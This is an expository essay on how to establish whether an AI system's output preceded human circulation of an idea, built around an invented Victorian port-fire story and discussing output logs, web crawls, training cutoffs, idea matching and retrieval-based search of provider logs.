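# Establishing whether an AI output came before human circulation of an idea

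## The question and the records that bear on it

The same idea sometimes appears both in the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and in what people write or say. The system may have repeated what people were already saying, people may have picked the idea up from the system, or each may have reached it separately. Dated records can help to tell these cases apart. The most useful are AI companies' logs of their chatbots' answers, web pages saved by crawlers and archives, the publication dates of books and articles, and developers' statements about their models' training text. Nobody designed these records to show who came first, and their dates refer to different events. For instance, a log records when an answer was sent, while an archive records when a page was saved, which may be years after the page first appeared.

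An idea enters human circulation when a person first states it where other people could find it, and this is the event to date on the human side. A draft that nobody else could see does not count as circulation.

In an invented case, a fire destroyed the warehouses of Velmouth, a port in the west of England, in 1868. The usual explanation is a dry summer and an overturned lamp. A stranger one is that the watchmen changed shifts by two different clocks. The outgoing watchmen went home at midnight by the railway clock, which kept London time. Their reliefs came on at midnight by the church clock, which kept local time and ran fourteen minutes behind. This left the harbour unwatched for fourteen minutes every night, and the fire took hold during that gap.

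The clock story appears in three places. On 14 November 2023 a user asked a chatbot why the Velmouth fire had spread so far, and the company's log contains an answer that includes the story. A member of a local-history forum told it in an undated post. A magazine printed it in March 2025 without giving a source.

The question is who told the clock story first, and what evidence would show it. By the known dates, the chatbot told it sixteen months before the magazine did, but the date of the forum post is uncertain. If its author wrote it in 2015, she told the story eight years before the chatbot, which may have learned it from her post. If she wrote it in December 2023, she may have got the story from the chatbot, perhaps because she was the user who asked. The forum member and the model may also both have got it indirectly from a fourth source that nobody has found, such as a letter to the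 Velmouth newspaper in the week after the fire. Or the user may have included the story in the question, in which case the chatbot was only repeating it.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains the training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model fills the gap more or less at random. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its predictions, and the predictions improve over millions of sentences. The sentences come from public web pages, blogs and forums, from partners who supply data, and from users and human trainers. Some of the training text is synthetic, meaning that a model generated it.

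An idea can enter a model during pre-training or post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as a process lasting weeks or months that uses billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using further datasets chosen for a purpose and rewards for good answers.

Once a model is trained, a user types a prompt (a question or instruction, plus any text supplied with it) and the model continues from there word by word. Several next words are usually plausible (after "she turned", for example, "right", "around" or "back"), so the choice is partly random and the same prompt can produce different answers. Asking the Velmouth chatbot again today would therefore not show what it answered in November 2023. Asking it where the story came from would not help much either. OpenAI says that its models keep only the adjusted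 weights, not copies of the sentences they train on, and the weights include no list of sources to look up.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and other components. A model can pass on the forum post's contents without having trained on it if the system ran a web search and added the page to the prompt.

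Without a search, the model can draw only on the prompt and its training. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, it said the model's knowledge of world events ran to April 2023. If the Velmouth chatbot ran on a model with that cutoff, its training data could have included a forum post from 2015 but not one from August 2023, assuming the stated date is right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against treating such dates as guarantees.

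Developers do not all mean the same thing by a cutoff, and one developer may publish two. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff", which covers the full range of the data. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these are August 2025 and January 2026. But Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the date up to which the same model was trained. Anyone checking whether an idea could have been in a model's training data needs the later date, because even sparse data from the five months in between may include a forum post about the idea.

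### What the records hold

An output log is a provider's stored record of prompts and responses with their times. Most logs are private, but a public collection of chats shows roughly what they contain. In *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues describe offering free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and publishing about a million of the conversations with the users' consent. Each turn holds the user's request, including the whole conversation up to that point, and the chatbot's response. The request matters as much as the response here, because it shows whether the user had already supplied the idea. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), which uses a later, larger release of the collection, notes that the logs give both the second at which the provider created each reply and the time at which WildChat's own server had received all of it.

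Providers' own logs are far larger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) covers a copyright suit in which the *New York Times* demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. So OpenAI still held conversations from the period in which the Velmouth user asked about the fire. Some conversations are deleted because users choose to delete them or privacy laws require it, and the size of that loss became an issue in the same litigation. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, US magistrate judge Ona Wang (2025) contrasted the "many, many billions of conversations" that OpenAI retains with the newspapers' suggestion that it had also deleted a significant number. She ordered the company to preserve, until further order, the output log data that it would otherwise delete. Finding one idea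 in these logs also means searching for paraphrases of it. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposed this kind of search for catching reworded AI text.

The most likely evidence for the forum post is a copy that somebody else made, such as one in a web crawl. A web crawl is a large collection of pages saved by a program, called a crawler, that visits web addresses. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, has crawled the web since 2008 and now publishes a crawl about once a month, each with more than two billion pages. The International Internet Preservation Consortium's *Common Crawl Foundation* describes these monthly crawls as samples of the web. The crawler prioritises pages near the centre of the web's network of links and skips pages that site owners ask it not to collect. A small forum about Velmouth may therefore be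 missing from some or all of the crawls.

A crawl can also show that a text was available for training. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that developers had trained at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. A copy of the forum post in a 2021 crawl would show that people could read the clock story before the chatbot gave its answer, and that anyone gathering training text could easily have obtained it. It would not show that a particular developer's filters let the post through.

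Web archives save copies of web pages so that readers can look them up later. The best known, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, has saved pages since 1996 and passed one trillion in October 2025 (Internet Archive, *One Trillion Web Pages Archived*, 2025). Edwards (2026), who manages the Internet Archive's infrastructure, puts the pace at 800 million pages a day. A page's first capture is the date on which a crawler or archive first saved it. Suppose the Velmouth thread's first capture is 9 February 2024, and the saved page already contains the post. If the archive's date is sound, the post existed by then. But its author may have written it that week or ten years earlier, so we can't tell from the capture whether she came before the chatbot.

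The magazine article has a publication date, which is supplied by the publisher and can differ considerably from the date an archive records. The Internet Archive's entry for *Lotts Internet Archive Zine 2025* (2025), a small self-published work by Megan Lotts, gives 1 October 2025 as the publication date and 4 December 2025 as the date it was added to the collection. The description gives only October as the time Lotts made it, so 1 October probably stands for the whole month. A publisher may also change an online text but keep its original publication date. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 Turbo, for example, now opens with a note that OpenAI has removed a line about automatic upgrades. The magazine's editors could likewise have added the clock story to the web version of their article long after March 2025.

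### Who wrote the words is a separate question

Much of the public argument about AI and authorship concerns wording. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from August 2026, when the detection program Pangram classed a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. Paul Gigot, the paper's opinion editor, defended him, saying that what matters is whether a piece reflects its author's original argument, but offered no chat logs or other evidence of how this one came about. Pangram's result and Gigot's defence are compatible, because the program classified the prose and Gigot was talking about the argument. *IdeaLens* calls these two matters prose provenance and idea provenance.

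An idea can come from a person and its wording from a model, or the reverse, and the same researchers built test material for both cases. In one set, models wrote documents from human plans ranging from a bare topic to a full outline. In the other, people wrote 50 stories themselves, following outlines of model-generated stories. Either could have happened at the magazine. The writer may have interviewed a retired harbour pilot who knew the clock story, then had a chatbot turn her notes into an article. Or she may have read the story in a chatbot's answer and written every sentence herself. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, take the view that a human idea stays human however heavily a model rewords it. The search for the first statement of an idea needs the same assumption, because otherwise every paraphrase would count as a new idea.

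Still, idea provenance doesn't establish who came first. The *IdeaLens* detector reduces a document to an outline and estimates whether its ideas came from a person or an AI. Suppose it correctly identifies an AI as the source of the magazine writer's clock story. The AI may have got the story from the forum, and the forum member may have been telling it for years. Showing that the forum had it first would take a dated copy of the post, because the text of the article wouldn't reveal it.

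### Why it matters who came first

The most obvious reason to ask whether an AI output came first is to assign credit. A person who publishes a discovery wants to know that no person or model had stated it before, and a company that announces a discovery by its model invites the same check. Shahriar and colleagues include academic integrity and clear attribution among their reasons for wanting to distinguish human ideas from generated ones. In mathematics, claims that a model found a result first have already led to disputes over older papers and unpublished human work.

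False beliefs raise a more practical problem. Language models sometimes produce false statements, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. Suppose the Velmouth church clock had kept London time since 1852, so the watch never had a gap. If the forum post is older than the chatbot's answer, the error may have started with a person, and correcting the forum is a sensible first step. If the chatbot's answer is older, the model may have made up the story, and may also have given it to other users who have not posted it yet.

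The answer also matters to researchers who study how culture changes. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a shift from AI as an amplifier of human culture to AI as a generator of it, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats generative systems as both independent sources of ideas and channels for existing ones. The board game Go is a standard example. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) starts from strategies that machines found and human players adopted, and examines the conditions such discoveries need to last, including that people can learn them, pass them on and see that they work. Go is a favourable case for dating because players record their games move by move, and few other parts of culture leave such a detailed record.

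*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI systems may come to participate in culture largely on their own, which could weaken the feedback that has helped keep culture in line with human interests. How far that has gone depends partly on how many new ideas the systems add and how much they repeat existing ones. The two are hard to separate because people post what a chatbot told them, developers collect the posts, and the next model trains on them.

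One way to measure influence is to count words. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) compares how often words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", appeared in podcasts and 360,445 academic talks on YouTube before and after the chatbot's release. This method suits habits of speech across a whole population, and it does not require knowing who said "delve" first. It is of little use for the clock story, which has three known tellings, one of them undated.

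## What counts as the same idea, and what being first proves

A claim that an AI was first with an idea may combine three separate claims. Precedence means that the AI output came before people first circulated the idea. Origination means that the model produced the idea without getting it from its training data, the prompt or a search. Influence means that people who state the idea got it from the AI output, directly or through others. Each can be true while the other two are false, as some variations on the Velmouth case show.

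Suppose a retired watchman printed the clock story in a pamphlet in 1871. Every paper copy has since disappeared, but a library once put a scan online, and the text entered the chatbot's training data before the library's website closed. The chatbot repeats the story in November 2023, the user mentions it to a friend at the magazine, and the magazine prints it. The chatbot influenced the magazine, but it was not the first to tell the story and did not invent it. A historian who searched every surviving source would still find nothing older than the log.

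Now suppose there was no pamphlet. The forum member worked out the story in 2015 from a railway timetable and the harbour's rule book. The chatbot put the same facts together in 2023 without having been exposed to the forum post, and the magazine writer worked the story out independently in 2025. All three originated the story. But the chatbot lacks precedence because it came eight years after the forum member, and it influenced nobody.

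Precedence can also occur without origination or influence. Suppose a user types a private theory about the clocks into the chatbot, which restates it in better English. Nobody has published the theory, so the chatbot's answer predates any human circulation, but the idea was the user's. If the user then drops the matter and the magazine writer reaches the same theory in the town archives, the chatbot has only precedence. If the chatbot had instead worked out the story in reply to a plain question, and the user had closed the window before reading the answer, it would have had precedence and origination but no influence, and the provider's log would be the only trace of the idea.

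The people involved may be unable to tell which of these cases they are in. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, imagine scholars who accept a paragraph from ChatGPT that closely follows a forgotten paper, "Smith (1975)", which none of them has read. Smith's ideas may have reached the model through the prompt, a search or its training. Or the model may have arrived at them by chance, and would have written the same paragraph if she had never published. Earp and colleagues think chance is more plausible for one obscure article than for a text like the Bible, which appears so often in training data that a model can quote it. Either way, Smith's 1975 publication rules out precedence but leaves open whether the model originated the ideas.

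### The argument in five premises

A full case that the chatbot told the clock story first, came up with it unaided and passed it on to people needs five premises:

1. The output existed at its logged date.
2. The output states the same idea as the later human texts.
3. No person had put the idea into circulation before that date.
4. Neither the training data, the prompt nor a search supplied the idea to the model.
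5. The later human statements descend from the output.

Premises 1 to 3 together establish precedence. Adding premise 4 supports the stronger claim that the model was first with an idea of its own. Influence requires premises 1, 2 and 5, but not 3 or 4, since a chatbot can pass on an idea that is old or that somebody else supplied.

Each premise could fail in the Velmouth case. Premise 1 would fail if the company's log did not show what the chatbot answered on 14 November 2023. Premise 2 would fail if the answer mentioned only "some confusion about the time" that night, which is hardly the clock story. Premise 3 would fail if a forum post from 2015 told the story, premise 4 if a user had supplied it to the chatbot, and premise 5 if a magazine writer had heard it from someone with no link to the chatbot.

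The premises also need different kinds of evidence. One good log entry can establish that the output existed. A single document can refute the claim that nobody had said the same thing before, but it cannot establish it. The same is true of the claim that nothing supplied the idea to the model, and in that case the relevant texts may be in training data that outsiders cannot inspect.

Evidence for premise 3 gives some support to premise 4. If no person had circulated the clock story, it is unlikely to have been among the web pages that a developer collected. But it could still have come from the prompt, private documents or another model's output. It also isn't safe to infer origination just because nobody recognises a source. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) predicts that models trained on scientific papers will reproduce ideas, proofs and research directions in new words and without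 credit. It also argues that users have no reliable way to tell whether a passage combines many sources or paraphrases one. Although this is an expectation rather than a measurement, it is a good reason to treat origination as a separate question.

Dates don't prove influence either. The magazine article appeared sixteen months after the chatbot's answer, which left plenty of time for the story to reach the writer, but the writer could also have produced the article without any influence from the chatbot.

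### How much detail belongs to the idea

Reading the two texts side by side may not be enough to settle Premise 2. People can agree on what both texts say and still disagree about whether they state the same idea, because they haven't decided how much of the detail has to match.

Suppose a search turns up two older texts about the Velmouth fire. A newspaper report of the 1868 inquest says that nobody was watching the harbour when the fire began. A 1931 guidebook says that the outgoing watchmen and their reliefs went by different clocks, that the harbour was unwatched for part of every night, and that the fire took hold during that time. It does not name the clocks or say how long the gap lasted. Whether the chatbot was first depends on how its idea is described.

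| Description of the idea | Earliest match | Was the chatbot first? |
|---|---|---|
| The fire spread because nobody was watching the harbour. | Inquest report, 1868 | No, it was 155 years late |
| The two shifts went by clocks that disagreed, which left the harbour unwatched every night, and the fire took hold in the gap. | Guidebook, 1931 | No, it was 92 years late |
| The outgoing watchmen left by the railway clock, their reliefs came by the church clock fourteen minutes later, and the fire took hold in the gap. | None with a date before the chatbot's answer | Yes, unless an older text turns up |

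All three descriptions of the chatbot's answer are accurate, but people will tend to prefer the most detailed one if they want to credit the chatbot and the broadest if they want to deny it credit.

Adding detail to a description can only remove matches, so the earliest match either stays the same or becomes more recent. If nobody had stated a broad version of the idea before the chatbot, nobody had stated a more detailed version either. But a detailed version can be new even when the broad version is not. A fair claim that the chatbot came first therefore uses the broadest description for which the claim is true, and a fair objection uses the most detailed description that the older source meets. In the hypothetical case, both sides could then agree that the guidebook already had the explanation and that the chatbot was the first known source to name the clocks and give the fourteen minutes.

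A description of the idea can be too detailed, because the later human texts must fit it too. If the magazine had written "about a quarter of an hour", a description that specifies fourteen minutes would exclude the magazine along with the guidebook. The chatbot might then be first with the fourteen-minute version, but that would not mean it had stated a shared idea before the magazine did. A broader description makes it easier to show that the output and the later texts agree, but harder to show that nobody said the same thing earlier.

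Combinations cause similar trouble. Suppose there is no guidebook, only a railway notice saying that the station clock keeps London time and a harbour rule book telling the reliefs to report by the church clock. Together they contain most of what someone would need to work out the clock story, but neither mentions the fire, and nobody is known to have combined them. By the definitions used here, no person had circulated the idea, because no person had stated it. A reader may still reasonably think that only a small step remained. Precedence concerns who stated an idea first and doesn't measure how hard the idea was to reach.

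The best way to avoid choosing a convenient description of the idea is to write the description before looking for older sources. The writer should have the output and the later human texts at hand, and should separate the essential parts from those that may vary. For the clock story, the essentials might be that the two shifts went by clocks that disagreed, that this left the harbour unwatched every night, and that the fire took hold in the gap. The particular clocks and the number of minutes may vary. Readers who do not know the dates of the texts can then judge each one against the description and record partial matches separately. The 1931 guidebook matches this description, and nobody can exclude it later by deciding that the fourteen minutes were essential.

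This procedure stops people from adjusting the description to suit the result, but it doesn't show that they chose the right description. Another careful person might have treated the railway clock as essential, reasoning that the clash between railway time and local time makes the story interesting. Disputes also often begin because somebody has already found an older source, and by then it is too late to write a description without knowing about it. In that situation, it is probably better to report the result for two or three descriptions, as in the table, than to defend a single one.

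### Experiments on recognising reworded ideas

Expert judgements of novelty show how much the choice of threshold matters. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language processing to presume plagiarism and look for older sources behind 50 research documents that models had written. Thirty-six were new proposals on 12 topics that the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that earlier projects had made public, including ten papers by The AI Scientist. The experts were to consider only papers available by April 2024, the training cutoff of the model that wrote the new proposals.

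The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant that the document's method matched the method in one or two earlier papers step for step. A 4 meant that a significant portion of the method combined pieces from two or three earlier papers. A 3 meant that it bore a fair resemblance to existing methods but did not match them exactly, a 2 meant that the resemblance was very slight, and a 1 meant that the document was completely new. For each document that scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the supposed sources' authors. After the replies, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. The number was 18 (36%) when they included cases where they could not reach the authors.

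With those unconfirmed cases included, the share of documents with an older source depends heavily on the score at which two ideas count as the same. It is 18% if only a 5 counts, 36% if a 4 is enough, 68% if a 3 is enough, and 96% if a very slight resemblance is enough. The experts considered two of the 50 documents completely new. The experts and the source authors knew the work well but sometimes disagreed about how closely a document matched its source. The published counts imply that source authors replied about 18 documents that had first received a 4 or 5, and that six of those, a third, then dropped to a 3 or a 2.

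The instructions to the judges probably mattered as well. Gupta and Pruthi generated the new proposals with a method from an earlier study by Si and colleagues. In that study, expert reviewers with no reason to suspect copying had rated model-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Yet two of the four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples received a confirmed 4 or 5 when experts looked for sources. An automatic check, in which a model compares a proposal with the ten most similar papers it finds in a database, had also missed the closest matches. All 50 documents came from models, so the study doesn't show how often human proposals would score as badly if experts suspected copying. It does show that an impression of novelty, even an expert's, is weak evidence that no person had the idea earlier.

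Some of this searching would be unnecessary if the wording of an idea revealed whether a person or a model had thought of it. Shahriar and colleagues tested whether it does. They extracted research problems from 846 computer-science papers published between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had six models propose their own solutions. Models then summarised the human and machine ideas and reworded the summaries four more times, in styles ranging from technical to simplified. At each of the five stages, classification programs tried to tell the human ideas from the machine ones. The best program scored 92.3 out of 100 at the first stage and 63.2 at the last, where guessing would score about 50. The average fall was 25.4 points, and simplified versions for non-experts were the hardest to classify.

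These figures are about where an idea came from, not whether it is still the same idea. Someone with the original paper might still recognise its idea in the fifth version, and the models were told not to add, remove or alter any idea when rewording. But repeated rewording removes most of the signs of who thought of the idea. So a forum post that retells the clock story in plain language will give little indication of whether its author got the story from a chatbot.

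Checking whether a text contains one particular idea can be much easier. Karjus (2023), in *Machine-assisted quantitizing designs*, gave GPT-4 100 artificial social-media posts and a pseudo-historical claim that Russians are descendants of the Huns. The model identified almost perfectly which posts contained the claim, even after they had been reworded, translated between English and Russian, or garbled as scanned text often is. As in the procedure recommended above, Karjus fixed the claim before giving the model any posts. The posts were simulated, though, and the claim is unusually blunt. A rambling forum post that refers to an idea only as "that business with the church clock" would be harder to classify.

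Someone looking for the earliest telling of a story must also find the text before judging it. Fact-checkers have a similar task when they look for earlier checks of a claim, perhaps in another language. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) was a competition with 179 participants to build systems that match social-media posts with earlier fact-checks. *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) reports that one team's system tended to struggle with informal language, ambiguous expressions and idioms, particularly in languages with little data. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues, 2025) covers posts and claims in 47 languages. It reports the best results when a language model re-ranked the candidates from a first search, and finds that matching across languages has characteristics of its own. If a Dutch captain who was in port in 1868 told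 the clock story in his memoirs, an English search could easily miss it.

Older programs often missed reuse of ideas even within English. The detector in Lee, Le and colleagues (2023), *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, caught between 87% and 99% of word-for-word copying in two test collections, but only between 30% and 41% of cases where a text kept just the core content of its source in a longer or shorter form.

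Newer systems do better under favourable conditions. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose organisers had models merge two to four real scientific papers into a new one, telling them to paraphrase and not to copy long passages. Six teams then tried to find the sources of 200 such papers in a collection of 100,000. On average, the best system placed 85.4% of a paper's sources among its first ten results. The figure was 57.7% for BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. The organisers think BM25 did so well because technical terms often remain after heavy paraphrasing. They also noticed that models rarely change numbers when rewording a text, but matching numbers alone found only 17.0% of the sources, so searching for "fourteen minutes" would probably be a poor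 way to look for the clock story.

Many of the systems found one source and missed the others. When a model had merged two papers and then added a third, the systems often found only the third. A search for the origins of a combined idea may likewise find the source of only one part and make the rest seem new.

Real disputes are harder than this competition, where every source was certain to be in the collection and the organisers had filtered the merged papers to keep those with recoverable traces of their sources. The organisers also made a less controlled set of 543 papers by giving a model three sources at once, without filtering the results. Although they knew which papers the model had received, they were unsure whether some of the results contained enough source material to count as plagiarism. Even in the filtered set, one paper was about digital health tools while its sources were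 about video production and image recognition, and the model appeared to have made up the content. So the presence of a text in the prompt does not prove that the text supplied the idea.

A search can also make the opposite error and report a shared idea where there is only a shared topic. Any two articles on the Velmouth fire will mention the harbour, the warehouses and the year. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two. A language model measures how predictable the words of a suspicious text are, first without a possible source and then with it in view. If the source makes the text considerably easier to predict, this is evidence of reuse. On pairs of news articles about the same event, the method reported reuse in only 0.125% of cases. Independent rediscovery may be a harder test. If the forum member and the magazine writer had each worked out the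 clock story in full, one text could make the other more predictable even though neither writer had seen the other's work.

### The objection that ideas have no sharp boundaries

A more basic objection is that ideas cannot be counted or dated in this way. Explanations of a fire differ by degrees, and writers build on what they have read without noticing. There may be no fact about whether the 1931 guidebook and the chatbot stated one idea or two. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that the line between an individual's innovation and the common stock of thought is often blurry. On this view, it makes little sense to ask who had an idea first, and the experts' disagreements over the research documents are unsurprising.

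One reply is to make the claim about a fixed description instead of about "the idea". For example, one could say that before 14 November 2023, no person had publicly stated that the Velmouth watchmen changed shifts by clocks that disagreed and that the fire took hold in the resulting gap. Because this claim is about what people said and when, it can be true or false even if ideas have no natural boundaries, and a single older text can refute it. Anyone who says that the chatbot merely repeated an old idea also has to say what the old text and the chatbot's answer have in common.

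I think the reply succeeds against the charge that such claims are meaningless, but it doesn't remove all vagueness.

The wording of a description also leaves borderline cases. If an 1890 memoir describes the reliefs as "always a little behind the railway", readers may disagree about whether the writer meant two clocks or that the men were late. A careful description makes such cases rarer, and recording partial matches separately at least keeps them visible.

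A claim to be first can also be true under one description of the idea and still not matter. The chatbot was almost certainly the first to produce the exact wording of its answer, but that doesn't matter to anyone studying the fire. No rule determines which description matters, so people have to argue for one based on their purpose. Someone correcting a false belief about the watch can use a broad description, because every version of the story repeats the mistake, but assigning credit usually requires a narrower one. Martin (2026), in *Automated plagiarism*, points out that a writer on evolution need not cite Darwin or Wallace for their well-known theory, but that using somebody's specific idea without credit is different.

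Ideas can be described more precisely in mathematics than in local history, because a numbered question, such as 281 or 397 in the collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős, has a fixed statement. But people who agree on the statement can still disagree about whether an older theorem already contained the answer, or whether a second proof of the same result is a new idea.

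## What a provider's output log can date

The first of the five premises is that the output existed at its logged date. Testing this in the Velmouth case means finding the entry of 14 November 2023 among billions of others and having some reason to trust its date. Checking for an older entry that contains the same story is also worthwhile. Finding the entry is easy if the user remembers the conversation. But if people have only the clock story and a suspicion that a chatbot once produced it, someone has to search the log for the idea.

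### How a log search works

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed that a provider store everything its model writes and search that log for a suspect text. They wanted to catch people who pass off a model's text as their own after a program has reworded it. Rewording defeats many detectors because they look for signs of machine writing in the text itself, which a log search doesn't need. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) classes this method with watermarking because a provider has to prepare both in advance. Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words as it writes, and a log search can find only the answers that the provider stored.

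A search for an idea would go as follows:

1. The provider stores every output together with its time.
2. It puts each output into a searchable form. One option is a word index, which lists the outputs that contain each word. Another is a vector, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Someone submits a query, such as a paragraph telling the clock story, and the provider converts it in the same way.
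4. A program scores the query against every stored output. With vectors, the score for output *i* is *s*ᵢ = (*q* · *y*ᵢ) / (|*q*| |*y*ᵢ|), where *q* is the query's vector and *y*ᵢ is the output's. An exact copy scores 1, and the score falls as the meanings diverge.
5. Every output that scores above a threshold *T* counts as a match.
6. The program sorts the matches by time, and a person reads them from the oldest onwards.

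Lowering the threshold catches heavier rewording but also lets in texts that merely resemble the query. With the vector program that Krishna and colleagues used, pairs of human paraphrases scored 0.76 on average and random pairs of paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09. Two answers about the Velmouth fire would probably score in between if only one mentioned the clocks.

The sixth step is an addition to the published method, which uses only the highest score and attributes the text to the model if that score exceeds *T*. This is enough to detect a copied essay, but precedence depends on the earliest match, and the most similar output may have been generated much later.

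Suppose a search for the clock story, with a threshold of 0.6, finds three answers in the Velmouth provider's log:

| Date of answer | Score | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2023 | 0.62 | The watchmen's clock ran slow, and the reliefs were often late |
| 14 November 2023 | 0.81 | The clock story |
| 2 May 2025 | 0.97 | The clock story, in nearly the same words as the magazine |

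The published method would pick the answer from May 2025, two months after the magazine article, and make it look as though the chatbot had repeated the magazine. Taking the oldest match would also be wrong, because that answer, from August, mentions only one clock. Reading the matches from oldest to newest and stopping at the first one that fits the description of the idea would correctly identify the answer from 14 November.

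Someone has to read the matches because the oldest one is often false. If a search returns one correct match and *k* false ones, all scattered at random over the same period, the chance that the correct one is the oldest is 1/(*k* + 1). With nine false matches, the oldest match is false nine times out of ten.

### How well the search finds reworded text

Krishna and colleagues tested the method on two stores of 15 million model-written outputs each, one in the style of Project Gutenberg books and the other in the style of Wikipedia articles. They used a program to reword about 2,000 of the outputs and then searched for the originals, with the threshold set so that 1% of human-written passages would wrongly match. The search found the originals for 97.3% of the reworded book passages and 80.4% of the reworded Wikipedia passages.

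As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, the share found fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia. A larger store is more likely to contain something that resembles a given human text by chance, so keeping false positives at 1% requires a higher threshold, which excludes more of the genuine matches.

A provider's log is much larger than either store. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a popular chatbot answering 5 million queries a day would produce almost two billion entries in a year, more than a hundred times as many as in their test. If the Wikipedia rate kept falling by the same amount with each doubling of the store, it would fall to about 63% at that size. This is a crude extrapolation from one experiment. The researchers are optimistic because they used simple search programs and better ones exist. They also note that a test with a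 billion outputs probably requires a provider's private data.

Storage and computing time are smaller problems. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT produced about a trillion tokens a month in 2023 (a token is a word or part of a word). A month's output would take up five terabytes, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk, and an ordinary laptop would take 130 seconds to search it.

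The word index did better than the vectors. On the most heavily reworded answers from one model, it found 95.2% of the originals and the vectors found 75.4%, in a store that also held two other models' answers to the same questions. A word index should help with the clock story, because few answers contain the word "Velmouth", but it won't help if the person retelling the story calls the town "a port in the west".

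Short queries did far worse. In a store of 2 million outputs, the search found fewer than 25% of reworded passages when the query was 20 tokens long, which is about the length of "The outgoing watchmen left by the railway clock and their reliefs came by the church clock." The rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens. The researchers made their short queries by cutting passages off after the first few words, which may not be the distinctive ones, so a query written to express one idea might do better.

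In other ways, though, a retold idea is harder to find than the passages in these tests. The rewording program kept nearly all of a passage's content. Three professional teachers and editors rated its paraphrases, and more than 80% of their ratings were "equivalent" or "nearly equivalent" to the original. But people who retell a story keep the part they like. The Velmouth answer may have spent four paragraphs on the dry summer, the overturned lamp and the wooden roofs, and two sentences on the clocks. Its vector represents the whole answer, so a query about the clocks might not be close to it. The provider could index each paragraph separately, but that would multiply both the entries and the accidental matches.

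Later work has mostly cited or adapted the method. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) mentions searching stored outputs as an effective defence against paraphrasing, but does not retest it. *FAID* (2025) uses a related technique to classify texts by the kind of author. Its classifier did 15–30% worse on unfamiliar data, so the researchers added a database of example texts for comparison. Because those examples were chosen for classification and are not a full log of what a provider's model wrote, *FAID* gives no error rate for a log search. The nearest test with retold ideas is the plagiarism competition described in the previous section, but it used scientific papers instead of a provider's log.

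### Why a match is often wrong

How far to trust a match depends partly on how common it is for ideas to begin with the model. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 ideas that people are circulating, 10 of which began with the provider's model, and searches the log for each. If the search detects 80% of the ideas that began with the model and has a 1% false positive rate, it returns 8 correct matches and about 10 false ones from the other 990 ideas. About 45% of the matches are therefore correct.

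In general, if a share *p* of the ideas began with the AI, the search finds a share *d* of those, and the false positive rate is *f*, then the share of matches that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table shows how this share changes with *p*, *d* and *f*.

| Ideas that began with the AI, per 1,000 | Share of these found | False positive rate | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
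|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 10 | 25% | 1% | 2.5 | 9.9 | 20% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |

Cutting the false positive rate tenfold improves the result greatly, while finding nearly all the AI-first ideas barely improves it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that even a 1% false positive rate is probably too high in practice. The result depends most on the share of circulating ideas that began with an AI, which nobody knows.

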